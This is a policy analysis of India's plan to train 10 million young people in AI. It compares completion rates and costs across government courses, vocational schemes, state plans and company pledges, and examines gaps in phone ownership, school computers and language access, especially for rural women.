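The government has also increased funding for FutureSkills PRIME, allocating 1.37 billion rupees for 2026–27, up from 985 million the year before and 560 million the year before that, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 6,339 Enrolments Under FutureSkills PRIME, 3,630 Certified*. Spread over 10 million people, the 2026–27 budget would come to 137 rupees each, which might pay for video hosting and some publicity but hardly for a teacher.

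### How many enrolments 10 million certificates would take

SOAR's early results were poor. In March 2026 Chaudhary told the Lok Sabha that nearly 29,800 of 230,000 learners, or about 13%, had earned certificates, according to Telecom Live's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. KNN India's breakdown shows 25,593 certificates among 190,274 students (13.5%) and 4,178 among 40,627 educators (10.3%). Educators earned certificates at only a slightly lower rate even though their course was three times as long, perhaps because teachers have a professional reason to finish. By August more than 100,000 of SOAR's 517,000 learners, or 19%, had certificates.

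SWAYAM, the government's national platform for university courses, has a lower certification rate and a much longer record. It had over 61 million enrolments and 5.37 million certifications by June 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's digital, education reforms reach over 1.49 lakh schools* (2026). However, its certificates are harder to get because learners generally have to pay for a supervised final exam, and many who watch all the free lectures never register for it.

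Dividing 10 million by each completion rate gives the number of enrolments the government would need.

| Programme | Date | Enrolled | Completed or certified | Rate | Enrolments needed for 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAYAM | June 2026 | 61 million | 5.37 million | 9% | 114 million |
| SOAR | March 2026 | 230,000 | 29,800 | 13% | 77 million |
| SOAR | August 2026 | 517,000 | 100,000 | 19% | 52 million |
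| YUVA AI for All | July and August 2026 | 8.5 million | 2.65 million | 31% | 32 million |
| FutureSkills PRIME | August 2026 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 57% | 18 million |

To train 10 million people in a year at SOAR's early completion rate, the government would need about 211,000 enrolments a day, which would add up to more than SWAYAM has had in its whole history. At YUVA AI for All's rate, it would need 88,000 a day, 2.4 times what that course averaged up to July. Even at FutureSkills PRIME's rate, it would need about 49,000 a day.

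The 31% completion rate for YUVA AI for All is probably a little high, because the enrolment total is from 8 July and the completion total is from five weeks later, when more people had enrolled. If enrolments continued at their average pace, the rate in August was about 27%, and 10 million completions would require 37 million enrolments.

The 27% completion rate also combines government employees with young people who sign up voluntarily. Among government employees on iGOT, 64% of enrolments in YUVA AI for All had led to a completion by March. FutureSkills PRIME had only 1.3 million completions across all its courses in August, so unless MeitY excludes YUVA AI for All from that total, more than half of the 2.65 million people who finished the course must have done so elsewhere. Many were probably officials on iGOT. The completion rate among young people who sign up voluntarily may well be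 below 27%.

### Whether low completion is normal

Chaudhary gave Parliament no reason for SOAR's 13% completion rate. According to Telecom Live, officials in his ministry told the press that free, open courses of this kind typically have completion rates of 5% to 15% worldwide, and that many of SOAR's learners might have paused before finishing the course or the assessment.

Katy Jordan's *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (2015) found a median completion rate of 12.6% across 221 massive open online courses (MOOCs), almost the same as SOAR's. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente's *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) found that only 3.13% of all participants in MIT and Harvard courses on edX completed their courses in 2017–18.

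However, this comparison makes SOAR look better than it should. The MOOCs in this research were typically university courses lasting several weeks, and Jordan found that shorter courses had higher completion rates. Rates in her data ranged from 0.7% to 52.1%, so low completion is common but not inevitable. A 15-hour module for schoolchildren should beat the median for university courses, and a 4.5-hour course should beat it comfortably. By that standard, YUVA AI for All's result is decent and SOAR's early result is weak.

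Enrolling in a free course costs nothing, so many people sign up just to have a look, and someone who leaves after the lesson on prompts may have got what they came for. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found a completion rate of 46% among learners who had paid for a verified certificate, which suggests that a low rate can come from casual sign-ups as well as from bad teaching. Those who paid were presumably keener to begin with, so charging everybody would mostly drive the others away.

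The defence suits a platform whose purpose is open access. It is less useful to a government that has promised to train 10 million people, because at a normal completion rate the government would still need 77 million enrolments.

### What helps people finish

Experiments suggest that the cheapest idea, sending learners a message or having them write a plan, does very little. *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* (René Kizilcec, Justin Reich, Michael Yeomans and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that randomly assigned such exercises to about a quarter of a million students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Planning exercises raised activity in the first few weeks but had no effect on completion. Earlier, smaller studies had often found effects about ten times as large.

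A more promising exercise for India had students write about how a course connected with their own values. Completion rose among learners in developing countries, but only in courses where those learners had been falling behind the rest. Trying this in YUVA AI for All would cost little, but the results are no reason to assume it would work there.

Rachel Baker, Brent Evans and Thomas Dee asked randomly chosen learners to say when they would watch the lectures (*A Randomized Experiment Testing the Efficacy of a Scheduling Nudge in a Massive Open Online Course*, 2016). Among 18,043 participants, the request had no effect on early activity and, if anything, slightly reduced persistence later.

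Stronger commitments do better. Richard Patterson (2018), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, randomly offered students in one online course software that let them set advance limits on their time on distracting websites. Students offered this software were 40% more likely to complete the course than the control group, and their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher. A reminder tool and a distraction blocker had no clear effect. If SOAR got the same relative gain, its early completion rate would rise from 13% to about 18%, and the enrolments needed would fall from 77 million to 55 million. That would be a large reduction from a piece of software, but the evidence comes from a single course whose learners had volunteered to install the tool.

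YUVA AI for All and SOAR are both self-paced, so learners have no deadlines and can keep putting the courses off. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, paid students to proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own deadlines found fewer, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. The experiment was small and did not involve an online course, but it supports running YUVA AI for All in cohorts, for example with a new group starting every Monday and one module due each day until Saturday. It is less certain that having classmates who notice when someone stops would help, because people who join scheduled courses are often more committed anyway.

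College credit gives students a reason to finish a course even after their curiosity fades, and QS recommends AI modules that carry it. But the credit may not count towards a qualification the student is already working towards. Arizona State University let anyone in the world take first-year courses on edX and pay for credit only after passing. Inside Higher Ed reported in *Less Than 1%* (2015) that 323 of the 34,086 people who registered in the first round qualified for credit. SWAYAM's courses can count towards Indian degrees, but its completion rate is still 9%.

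The AI courses also carry very little credit. A SOAR student module is worth half a credit and NIELIT's version of YUVA AI for All is worth 0.15, while a full year of study under India's credit framework is worth 40. Students are unlikely to rearrange a term for 0.15 of a credit. A university could get round this by making the course part of a compulsory subject, so that students have to complete it to pass that subject.

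Local facilitators probably help more than any of these, although the evidence comes from weak comparisons. In 2012 MIT offered an online course in electronic circuits. *Studying Learning in the Worldwide Classroom* (Lori Breslow, David Pritchard, Jennifer DeBoer and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 155,000 people registered and 7,157, or under 5%, earned certificates. San José State University then used the same material with its own engineering students, who watched the videos at home and solved problems in teams with an instructor. *The Transformative Potential of Blended Learning* (Khosrow Ghadiri and colleagues, 2013) reports that 91% of them passed, compared with 55% to 59% in the university's conventional classes. However, students were not randomly assigned to the classes, and engineering students working for a grade would finish more often than members of the public online even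 without an instructor. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the online course and the San José class was due to the instructor.

Indian data are no clearer. Andhra Pradesh certified 108,895 of the 153,783 people who enrolled in FutureSkills PRIME's AI and big data courses over three years, or 71%, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh leads nation in AI and big data certifications*. The article credits a NIELIT centre in Tirupati and 22 local facilitation centres for digital literacy. But dividing the article's certificate counts by the enrolments reported in Kashmir Life gives a slightly higher rate for Karnataka, at 75%, compared with 66% for Maharashtra and Telangana and 53% for Jammu and Kashmir. A state's rate could reflect its support centres or how many of its learners were already in engineering colleges.

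Facilitators need not be prohibitively expensive for a short course. NIELIT's file is based on batches of 30, so 10 million people would make about 333,000 batches. If each facilitator led a new batch through the 4.5-hour course every working day, around 1,300 facilitators could cover them all in a year. Rooms, computers and travel would cost more than the facilitators, and some learners would not turn up. Because the cheap nudges achieve so little, a trial in a few districts, with facilitators assigned by lottery, would help the plan far more than another round of reminder messages.

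### What raises completion only on paper

An official under pressure can raise a completion rate without anybody learning more, most easily by making the test easier. AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, requires at least 80% on every module assessment in its introductory AI courses, according to its *Certification for Invited and Public Learners*. NIELIT requires 50% on one paper, which a learner could reach while knowing almost nothing about half the syllabus. The file for SOAR's first module gives no pass mark, so whoever sets it has a good deal of control over SOAR's certification rate. An unsupervised quiz is even easier to pass, especially when the course has just taught learners to use a chatbot, because they can ask it for the answers.

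Compulsory sign-ups have a similar effect. If a college made every student finish YUVA AI for All before receiving an exam hall ticket, it would report a completion rate close to 100%, though some students would play the videos without listening. iGOT may already show a mild form of this, because officials take its courses at an employer's urging and had completed 74% of their enrolments in AI and emerging technologies by March. Making a course compulsory is defensible, since schools make most of what they teach compulsory and children learn from it, but its completion rate then depends more on the rule than on the course.

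A platform can also easily change its completion rate by changing which learners it counts in the denominator. FutureSkills PRIME's rate is 57% among people who enrolled or trained, but 38% among those who registered. A platform could push its rate higher by counting only learners who opened the second module.

SOAR's completion rate rose from 13% to 19% between March and August, which could reflect a real improvement or partly a shift towards shorter courses. SOAR gained about 286,000 learners and 70,000 certificates in that time, or roughly one new certificate for every four new enrolments, double the earlier rate. People who enrolled before March may have come back to finish, or the President's campaign may have attracted keener learners. But SOAR also grew from four long modules to 50 qualifications, including one that takes 4.5 hours, and a move towards short courses would raise the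 average even if no single course had improved. MSDE could resolve this by publishing enrolments and certificates for each course.

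## Teaching through institutes, states and companies

India already offers job training under PMKVY, year-long courses at vocational schools, and apprenticeships, all of which can teach a person far more about AI than a 4.5-hour video course can. But between April and December 2025, the three together took on only about 5,800 people in AI, fewer than finish YUVA AI for All on an average day.

### PMKVY's courses in new technologies

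By August 2026 PMKVY's fourth version had trained 544,000 people in "future skills" and certified 373,000 of them, according to Narayan. Only about 7% of those trained, or 39,104 people by June, had trained for AI roles. *Skill Gaps in Emerging Sectors* (2026), a reply to the Lok Sabha from the Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship, also lists drone operator and warehouse supervisor as future-skills jobs. In 2024–25 the scheme trained 54,363 electric vehicle service technicians, compared with 31,252 people in all the jobs with AI or machine learning in the title.

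The AI courses prepare people for specific technical jobs. The largest groups that year were machine learning engineers (7,234), data quality analysts (5,990) and database administrators (5,710). Someone who has never used a computer could start YUVA AI for All but would struggle with most of these courses.

AI training under the scheme then fell to 4,302 people in the first nine months of 2025–26. (The reply's total of about 35,900 by December 2025 is slightly below the number PIB gave for six months earlier, so officials have probably not always counted the same jobs.) The number of people trained in all trades also fell, from 2.04 million in 2024–25 to 153,000 in 2025–26, according to *PMKVY 4.0* (Chettri, 2026). The money released fell from 15.4 billion rupees to 2.7 billion over the same period, though MSDE had originally budgeted 19.2 billion for 2025–26.

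A revival in time for Modi's deadline would need money quickly. When MSDE replied to Parliament in August, it had released 783 million of the 14 billion rupees budgeted for 2026–27. The fourth version is due to end in 2026 and the government is still discussing a fifth, so the rules could change partway through Modi's one-year plan.

Chettri's figures for the last three financial years work out to about 8,500 rupees per person trained, or 12,100 per certificate. AI courses seem to have been cheaper. StartupTalky's *So Far, PMKVY 4.0 has Trained About 20,000 People in AI Courses* reports payments of 71.3 million rupees for 19,774 trainees, or about 3,600 rupees each, though some payments may have come later. The article dates these figures to December 2025, but it also places the February 2025 budget speech "last week", so the correct year is almost certainly 2024. That would also explain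 why its total is so much lower than the ministry's.

Training 10 million people would cost 36 billion rupees at 3,600 rupees each, or 85 billion at 8,500 each. Even the lower figure is more than twice PMKVY's budget for 2026–27.

### A one-year course with 512 students

The ITIs' main AI course is the year-long AI Programming Assistant. MSDE reported 439 trainees in the 2024 session and 512 in 2025, out of roughly 1.47 million ITI students.

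StartupTalky gives an almost identical number, 442 trainees, for the same course at 19 National Skill Training Institutes. MSDE's training directorate runs the course with Microsoft and the Edunet Foundation, a non-profit. If both counts cover the same session, almost nobody was taking the course at an ordinary ITI.

The ITIs have room for more students, but an empty place in a welding workshop is of little use for teaching programming. Chettri (2026) reports in *PM-SETU stumbles on first step* that 1.28 million of their 2.61 million seats were empty in 2023. By March 2026 MSDE had struck off 614 institutes that had filled no seats between 2022 and 2024. Manoj Kumar, a retired civil servant who ran technical education in Delhi, told Chettri that machines were outdated or broken and that instructors had no regular way to spend time in industry.

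A much shorter course looks more promising. The government has opened a 7.5-hour AI micro-credential to every ITI trainee in the country, according to StartupTalky. If all 1.47 million trainees took it, they would add more people to the total than any state plan announced so far, and they already have classrooms and instructors. The course would teach AI literacy rather than train people for a job, but it could still be useful, for example by teaching an electrician where AI gives bad wiring advice.

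### Apprenticeships and schools

Apprentices learn at work and earn a stipend. The government pays a quarter of it, up to 1,500 rupees a month, and the employer pays the rest, according to PIB. That makes apprenticeships fairly cheap for the state, but it can only offer a place if an employer wants an apprentice.

Few employers have wanted apprentices in AI. Narayan reports just over 3,000 AI and machine learning apprentices in three years. MSDE's annual figures rose from 184 in 2023–24 to 838 in 2024–25 and 969 in the first nine months of 2025–26. In those nine months, employers took on 17,119 apprentices as warehouse associates. Even if AI apprenticeships doubled every year, they would make almost no difference to a target of 10 million.

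Schools already have pupils in class, so teachers could take them through SOAR's modules together instead of leaving them to finish alone. Schools also have some experience with practical subjects. By December 2025, 25,140 schools were teaching job-related skills to more than 3.5 million students under the government's main school programme, according to PIB.

Teachers would be the main constraint. Only 4,178 educators had earned a SOAR certificate by March 2026. If each taught four classes of 40 pupils, they would reach about 670,000. Many Indian schools also start their year in April, which would leave only four months, including the summer holidays, to teach a new subject before Modi's deadline.

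Having used an Atal Tinkering Lab is not evidence of AI training, because these are general labs for invention and design. PIB counts more than 11 million students as "engaged" by the labs, already more than Modi promised to train, so including them would make the target appear to have been met.

### Time, cost and trainers

The table compares the slower channels with YUVA AI for All. A dash means that the sources for the enrolment figures give no cost.

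| Channel | Time per learner | People reached in AI | Government cost per learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YUVA AI for All | 4.5 hours | 2.65 million completions by August 2026 | About 140 rupees |
| PMKVY's AI courses | Varies by job | 39,104 trained by June 2026 | About 3,600 rupees |
| AI Careers for Women | 320 hours | Over 10,000 students by July 2026 | – |
| AI Programming Assistant | One year | 512 enrolled in the 2025 session | – |
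| AI apprenticeships | Varies by job | Over 3,000 in three years | Up to 1,500 rupees a month |

The cost for YUVA AI for All is FutureSkills PRIME's 2026–27 budget divided by 10 million, not actual spending per learner.

Trainers are probably harder to find than money. If classes have 30 students and a trainer teaches 1,200 hours a year, putting 10 million people through a 320-hour course in a year would take about 89,000 AI trainers, and a 1,200-hour course would take 333,000. IANS's *Over 1.6 crore candidates trained under PMKVY in last 10 years* reports that the National Skill Development Corporation had facilitated 232,000 trainer certifications by July 2025. Those certifications cover every trade, and someone certified to teach tailoring cannot quickly switch to teaching machine learning.

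Policy Circle's *ITI reform must start with trainers, not showpieces* argues that the government should fund ITI trainers before model institutes. This seems right for AI, because new computers can arrive in a few weeks, while a good instructor takes much longer to train and may get a better offer from a software company.

### PM-SETU's search for partners

The government's largest investment in vocational training is PM-SETU, the 600-billion-rupee scheme to upgrade 1,000 government ITIs. The central government is to pay 300 billion rupees, the states 200 billion and industry 100 billion, according to a reply in India's Parliament. Loans from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank will cover up to half of the central share.

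The scheme groups the institutes into clusters, each with a hub ITI and several smaller "spoke" ITIs around it. An "anchor industry partner" leads each cluster. Chettri sets out the steps:

1. The state asks companies for expressions of interest, a step it can skip if it has already consulted them.
2. It invites proposals, and companies submit a strategic investment plan for the cluster.
3. A state committee and then a national committee review the plan, and the national committee approves it.
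4. The partner sets up a non-profit company to manage the institutes.

The partner holds 51% of that company. In the first agreements, the central and state governments hold 24.5% each. The majority stake gives an employer real control over what the ITIs teach, which earlier schemes mostly did not. The employer also has to contribute money and run a group of schools, and its competitors can still hire the graduates.

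Many companies have not found that attractive. By the time of Chettri's report in May 2026, 19 states and territories had asked for expressions of interest and four had invited proposals. One reason, according to a Delhi official, was the required turnover of 20 billion rupees in the last three financial years. The official also asked why private companies would want to manage ITIs at all. A Rajasthan official thought the demand for money had put companies off. MSDE told a parliamentary committee that private firms had funds but lacked expertise in running ITIs, while state-owned firms would need clearance from the department that manages the government's shareholdings.

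Harshil Sharma, a labour economist, suggested to Chettri that the government should start with industries that already recruit ITI students, such as car makers around Pune. He also warned that rural clusters might have no suitable company nearby.

Progress has been faster since the summer. In July the national committee extended the scheme from a pilot to all 200 clusters and approved steps to involve state-owned firms, along with five plans worth 12.4 billion rupees, according to ProKerala's *Centre approves Rs 1,238 crore investment to modernise ITIs* (2026). In September it approved 7.35 billion rupees for clusters in Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh and Telangana, according to News On AIR's *Government approves ₹735 crore strategic investment plans for ITI clusters* (2026). Another 11.9 billion for five clusters followed, according to Organiser's *PM-SETU approves Rs 1,194.92 crore for five ITI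 clusters* (2026).

The first shareholders' agreements came in October. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal Nippon Steel India took on nine ITIs in Surat and Visakhapatnam, with an approved investment of 4.4 billion rupees, according to ProKerala's *Nine ITIs to be modernised under PM-SETU investment plan* (2026). The company has brought in a technical institute to handle the curriculum and train the instructors, which partly solves the problem of companies that don't know how to run a school. It is also the kind of employer Sharma had in mind, since steel plants need the technicians that ITIs train.

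Even so, only 15 of 205 clusters had got past the investment-plan stage after 18 months, according to Hindustan Times' *PM-SETU* (2026). In an internal review, MSDE admitted difficulty in "building acceptance towards a new implementation model". An earlier government scheme to create 35 model ITIs ended in March 2024, but only 19 had been fully upgraded by January 2026.

PM-SETU aims to train 2 million young people over five years, or 400,000 a year, across all trades. Even if it were already running at full capacity and every trainee studied AI, it would supply only 4% of Modi's target. The scheme will have almost no effect on the number of people trained in AI by August 2027, though it may help Indian manufacturing a lot in the 2030s.

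### State plans

Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, approved an AI mission in October 2026. Jagran's *यूपी के सभी जिलों में खुलेंगे AI सेंटर* (2026) reports that the mission will train 500,000 young people, produce 50,000 experts and open an AI centre in every district. More than 200 labs in ITIs, polytechnics, universities and engineering colleges will offer practical training in AI, data science and robotics, with the aim of certifying 100,000 technical students. Jagran does not say whether the 500,000 include the experts and technical students.

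The mission's budget of 2.25 billion rupees comes to 4,500 rupees for each of its 500,000 trainees, more than PMKVY seems to have spent per trainee on its AI courses. But the mission also has to pay for computing power, a shared data platform, support for 100 start-ups and an AI fellow in each district, paid 40,000 rupees a month. The remainder may be enough for the labs and a short course for everyone else.

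Uttar Pradesh's target also makes it less likely that the central government has quietly given each state a share of the 10 million. Gujarat's target matches its share of India's population, but Uttar Pradesh, with about a sixth of the population, would have to train around 1.7 million people, more than three times as many as it has promised.

Haryana's plan, which predates Modi's speech, is to train 200,000 young people in "AI-linked and industry-relevant skills", according to National Skills Network's *Weekly Newsbytes from NSN on Skill Development and Education* (2026). That wording would allow the state to count a good deal of training unrelated to AI.

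### What companies offer

According to TelecomTalk (2026), the National Skill Development Corporation's programme with Amazon Web Services is entirely online. Learners register and study Amazon's introductory material on AI and cloud computing, and those who seem ready can move on to AWS re/Start, an intensive course with live instructors, lab work and mentors. Those who finish it earn an Amazon certificate and get help finding interviews with local employers.

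Re/Start is a serious course that mainly teaches cloud computing. It covers networking, security, databases and programming, but only the fundamentals of AI. Whether its graduates count as "trained in AI skills" depends on how broadly the government defines that phrase.

Google and YouTube are working with the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting on 15,000 scholarships for people in media, animation and gaming. Shukla (2026), in *Govt launches AI skilling initiative to train 15,000 from creative, media*, reported the launch in March 2026. In the first phase, participants take Google's career certificates and its cloud courses on generative AI. The second phase includes hands-on projects, partly in person, and covers storytelling, Google's AI tools and how to do well on YouTube.

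The largest company pledges are for India as a whole. In January 2025 Microsoft promised to train 10 million people there in AI by 2030. That December it doubled the promise to 20 million and reported that it had trained 5.6 million since January. IBM promised the same month to train 5 million Indians in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing by 2030. Microsoft's reported total works out to about 500,000 people a month, a faster pace than that of YUVA AI for All, so most of that training was presumably short too.

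The practical case for using companies is strong. AI tools change every few months, and a company that sells one has a strong incentive to keep its course up to date, while a government syllabus can take months to revise. Companies also pay for much of the material. Employers may know an Amazon or Microsoft certificate better than one from a new government course.

The main objection is that the courses are also marketing. A student who learns cloud computing only on Amazon's system will have to relearn many of the details at an employer that uses Microsoft's or Google's. A lesson on YouTube's best practices benefits YouTube at least as much as the student. A company also has little reason to teach students when a cheaper rival product, or no AI at all, would do the job better.

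A vendor's course can be a good way to learn a trade, because skills in networking, databases and checking an AI's answers carry over from one product to another. The risk is greater in an introduction meant for millions of people, because many will have nothing to compare it with. The government could ask every partner to include exercises on at least one competing tool and to let an outside body set the test. It has enough potential partners to bargain with. According to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the corporation's digital courses already involve Microsoft, Intel and Cisco as well as Amazon.

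Students could be counted twice here too, once in MSDE's total and once in Microsoft's, because Microsoft helps deliver both SOAR and the AI Programming Assistant.

### How far the commitments go

The table adds up the specific commitments by states and companies, excluding Microsoft's and IBM's national pledges. For Gujarat, the last column includes only the part of its one-year target that falls before 15 August 2027, assuming an even pace. The other commitments have no reported end date, so the column counts them in full, as if all will finish in time. It also counts everyone trained as young, and both assumptions are generous.

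| Commitment | People | Period | Counted towards August 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat | 500,000 | One year from 30 November 2026 | 353,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 500,000 | No end date reported | 500,000 |
| Haryana | 200,000 | No end date reported | 200,000 |
| Amazon Web Services | 150,000 | No end date reported | 150,000 |
| Google and YouTube | 15,000 | No end date reported | 15,000 |
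| Total | 1,365,000 | | 1,218,000 |

The Amazon row does not add the 10,000 intensive places, because those learners start at the introductory level and are presumably among the 150,000.

The commitments in the table cover about 12% of the target. The remaining 14.4 million people in Microsoft's pledge, spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, would add 2.9 million a year, and IBM's pledge would add 1 million. That brings the total to 5.1 million, about half of what Modi promised. But the companies' pledges are not limited to young people, and the government's own totals will also include some of the same learners.

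Without the two national pledges, about 8.8 million people would still need training, and free government courses are the only existing option that could train most of them. YUVA AI for All would need completions at 2.4 times its average pace, all by young people not already counted elsewhere.

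## Reaching young people with poor access to devices, internet or English

The government could meet its target with online courses taken only by college students who have their own smartphones and good English. Kantha (2026), in *Can India's Skill Ecosystem Deliver an AI Skilling Target of 10 Million?*, cites a projection of 345 million young people in India by 2036, and 10 million is about 3% of that. Officials who only have to meet a headcount will tend to recruit these college students first.

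Young women in villages are the most likely to miss out, especially if they are poor. People who have left education and people who cannot take a test in English are also at risk.

### Who has a phone and who can use one

The most useful figures for ages 15 to 29 come from a telecom survey that the national statistics office ran from January to March 2025. It covered 34,950 households and 142,065 people, 82,573 of them in rural areas. The figures in the table come from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025).

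| Ages 15 to 29 | Rural women | Rural men | Urban women | Urban men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used a mobile phone in the last three months | 95.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Own a mobile phone | 56.9% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 87.4% |
| Used the internet in the last three months | 89.8% | 95.4% | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Sent a message with an attached file in the last three months | 78.7% | 87.7% | 86.2% | 91.1% |

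Almost all young Indians use the internet, but more than four in ten young women in villages do not own a phone and would have to borrow a device to take an online course.

The difference arises because NSS's *Comprehensive Modular Survey on Telecom* (2025) recorded separately whether a person was "able to use the internet using any device for any purpose", whether they "used internet at least once during last 3 months", and whether they owned a "smartphone/ touch phone/ big screen phone". A woman who had looked up one exam result on her brother's phone in the previous three months would count as an internet user but not as an owner. To count as an owner, she needed a phone with an active SIM card for her personal use, and if several people shared a phone, only its main user counted.

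The skill figures also overstate what people can do, because interviewers recorded people's own reports without testing them. Even so, Tewari (2025), in *Why India needs to urgently address gender gap in digital skills*, reports from the same survey that nearly half of rural women aged 15 to 29 could not send or receive email and that 22% did not know how to copy and paste, which is how most people move a chatbot's answer into a letter or a form. Tewari also describes 21% as unable to send an attachment, but that figure seems to be the share who had not sent one in the last three months, so some of them may know how.

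The ministry's summary does not split young people by income. The India Human Development Survey, whose interviewers visited 47,473 households between 2022 and 2024, includes income, though it covers ages 15 to 59. *The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (Ganguly, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks the households by spending, a common stand-in for income. In the poorest fifth, 22.1% of women used the internet, compared with 41.0% of men. Among women in the richest fifth, the figure was 46.5%. More than half of the poorest households had no internet access, and only 1.2% owned a computer.

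These results are much worse than the telecom survey's. Ganguly and colleagues found that 30.1% of rural women aged 15 to 59 used the internet, compared with 57.6% of all rural women over 14 in the telecom survey. Growth probably explains part of the gap, since internet use among rural women aged 15 to 29 rose from 72.8% in 2022–23 to 89.8% in early 2025, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In the National Family Health Survey, 58.6% of village women aged 15 to 49 said they had used the internet at least once, Oneindia reported. That survey covered 679,000 households in 2023–24, according to News On AIR's *NFHS-6 records gains in maternal and child health; institutional deliveries reach 90.6%* (2026).

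Surveys agree more closely on phone ownership than on internet use. Dataful's *Women’s internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain* reports that 57.4% of rural women in the health survey had a phone that they themselves use. This is almost the same as the telecom survey's 56.9%, although the age ranges differ. For an official planning a phone-based course, the ownership figure is probably a more reliable guide than any of the internet figures.

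### One hundred young women in villages

Suppose 100 rural women aged 15 to 29 want to take YUVA AI for All on their own phones without help. Applying the telecom survey's rates in turn gives a rough estimate of how many could.

| Requirement | Rate | Women remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns a mobile phone | 56.9% | 57 |
| The phone is a smartphone | 95.5% | 54 |
| Used the internet in the last three months | 89.8% | 49 |
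| Sent a message with an attached file in the last three months | 78.7% | 38 |

The smartphone rate covers rural phone owners of both sexes, so it may be slightly high for women. Sending an attachment is a proxy for being able to find a file, press the right buttons and submit something.

The same calculation gives about 65 out of 100 rural men, 60 urban women and 75 urban men.

Multiplying the rates assumes that they are unrelated, which is certainly wrong, because women who own smartphones are more likely than others to go online and send files. The number could be as high as 54, if all the smartphone owners could do both, or as low as about 33, if all 21 women who had not sent a file owned smartphones. It is probably nearer to 54, but even that leaves out almost half the women and does not account for whether the 54 can read the test.

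An email requirement could exclude many more. Nasscom has a sign-up page for the course as part of a joint project with CSC, the company behind India's Common Services Centres, where villagers go for online government services. The form requires the email address the learner will use to log in to FutureSkills PRIME. If only about half the women can use email, the 38 in the table fall to about 20. This estimate is again too pessimistic, because women with smartphones are more likely to use email, and many people have an address from setting up their phone. But email is an odd requirement for villagers, and letting them register with a phone number and a one-time code would remove the need for it.

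About 39 of the 100 women use a phone but do not own one, more than the number who are not online. Mitali Nikore of the research group Nikore Associates told IndiaSpend, which first published Tewari's article, that male relatives often control women's online activity. Cheaper phones would not solve this, because families may see a phone as a risk to an unmarried woman's reputation and, after marriage, as a distraction from caring for the household.

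### Computers in schools

Schools with computers could reach girls who have no phone. PIB's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) reports that 69.9% of the 1.467 million schools in the Education Ministry's annual data had computers in 2025–26, and 67.4% had internet access.

Anand (2026), in *Years after NEP spoke of digital literacy, 3 of 4 govt schools*, found a much lower number in the same data by counting only working desktop computers. Only 25.5% of government schools had one, compared with 63.2% of private schools that receive no state aid. Even if every non-government school had one, the national share would be about 49%, so the official 69.9% presumably includes laptops, tablets and other devices, and perhaps some machines that no longer work.

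The share of schools with any computer was 47.7% in 2022–23, according to the Ministry of Education's *Unified District Information System for Education (UDISE+) 2025-26* (2026), and has since risen by 22 percentage points. The share of government schools with a working desktop rose by 5.3 points over the same period. The first measure includes tablets, which are good enough for a video course, so the growth is welcome. But a school with a single tablet in the head teacher's office would also count as having a computer.

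Working desktops are available in 95.2% of government schools in Punjab and 85.8% in Tamil Nadu, but only 9.5% in Bihar, 7.6% in Madhya Pradesh and 6.4% in Uttar Pradesh. Some of the schools without them are primary schools, which matter less here because SOAR starts in Class 6. Among Bihar's government schools with Class 6 or above, 19% had a computer lab in 2024–25 and 86% had internet, according to the Ministry of Education's *Functional Computer Labs and Internet in Government Schools* (2026). In most of these schools, a teacher could show the class a lesson on one connected device, but pupils could not each take an online test.

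Schools and colleges cannot reach people who have already left. The National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026), which covered 270,472 households, estimates that 25.0% of people aged 15 to 29 are not in employment, education or training. Only 5.0% of the age group had received or were receiving formal vocational or technical training. Adding AI lessons to existing vocational courses is sensible, but on its own it would miss nearly everyone in the age group. Kantha cites the 5% figure to argue that India should strengthen its skill system before adding more programmes. That is reasonable long-term advice, but it would be hard to follow by August 2027.

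### Eleven languages and an English exam

The Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) has done more about language than about devices. In January 2026 it said YUVA AI for All would be available in Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu, as well as English. The 11 Indian languages include most of the country's largest, but only half of the 22 listed in the constitution. Urdu is not among them, although the ministry published the announcement in Urdu.

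The choice of language is narrower in practice because it depends on where a person takes the course. In March, iGOT had only the English and Hindi versions. Coursera's version is in English, and the IndiaAI videos on YouTube do not lead to a certificate.

Testing is further behind. NIELIT's exam is only in English, so someone who understood every lesson in Odia could fail because she could not read the questions. MeitY's announcement of the 11 languages does not mention translating a test. It is also unclear how much of SOAR is available in Indian languages.

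Translating the multiple-choice test would probably cost less than fixing any other problem in the plan. The test is far shorter than 4.5 hours of video, and the translators have already chosen words for terms such as "machine learning" in each language. Somebody would need to try the translated questions on a few hundred learners, because a clumsy translation can make an easy question hard. After that, recorded audio of each question would help people who speak a language better than they read it.

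### Shared phones, broadcasts and village centres

A woman who borrows a phone can study only when its owner does not need it. Splitting YUVA AI for All into 15-minute lessons would let her complete it in 18 sittings. The platform would have to save progress by learner rather than by phone number, so that two sisters sharing a phone could receive separate certificates. It should also let people download lessons as small files or audio, since a family phone may have little data left by evening.

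Television and radio need no internet data. The government already teaches by broadcast through SWAYAM PRABHA and PM e-VIDYA, and the DIKSHA platform has material in 135 languages, according to Prokerala. A broadcast can explain what AI is and warn people about false answers and scams, but viewers cannot practise writing a prompt on a television, and nobody knows who watched. Broadcasts would therefore work better as preparation for a session at a local centre than as training that counts towards the 10 million.

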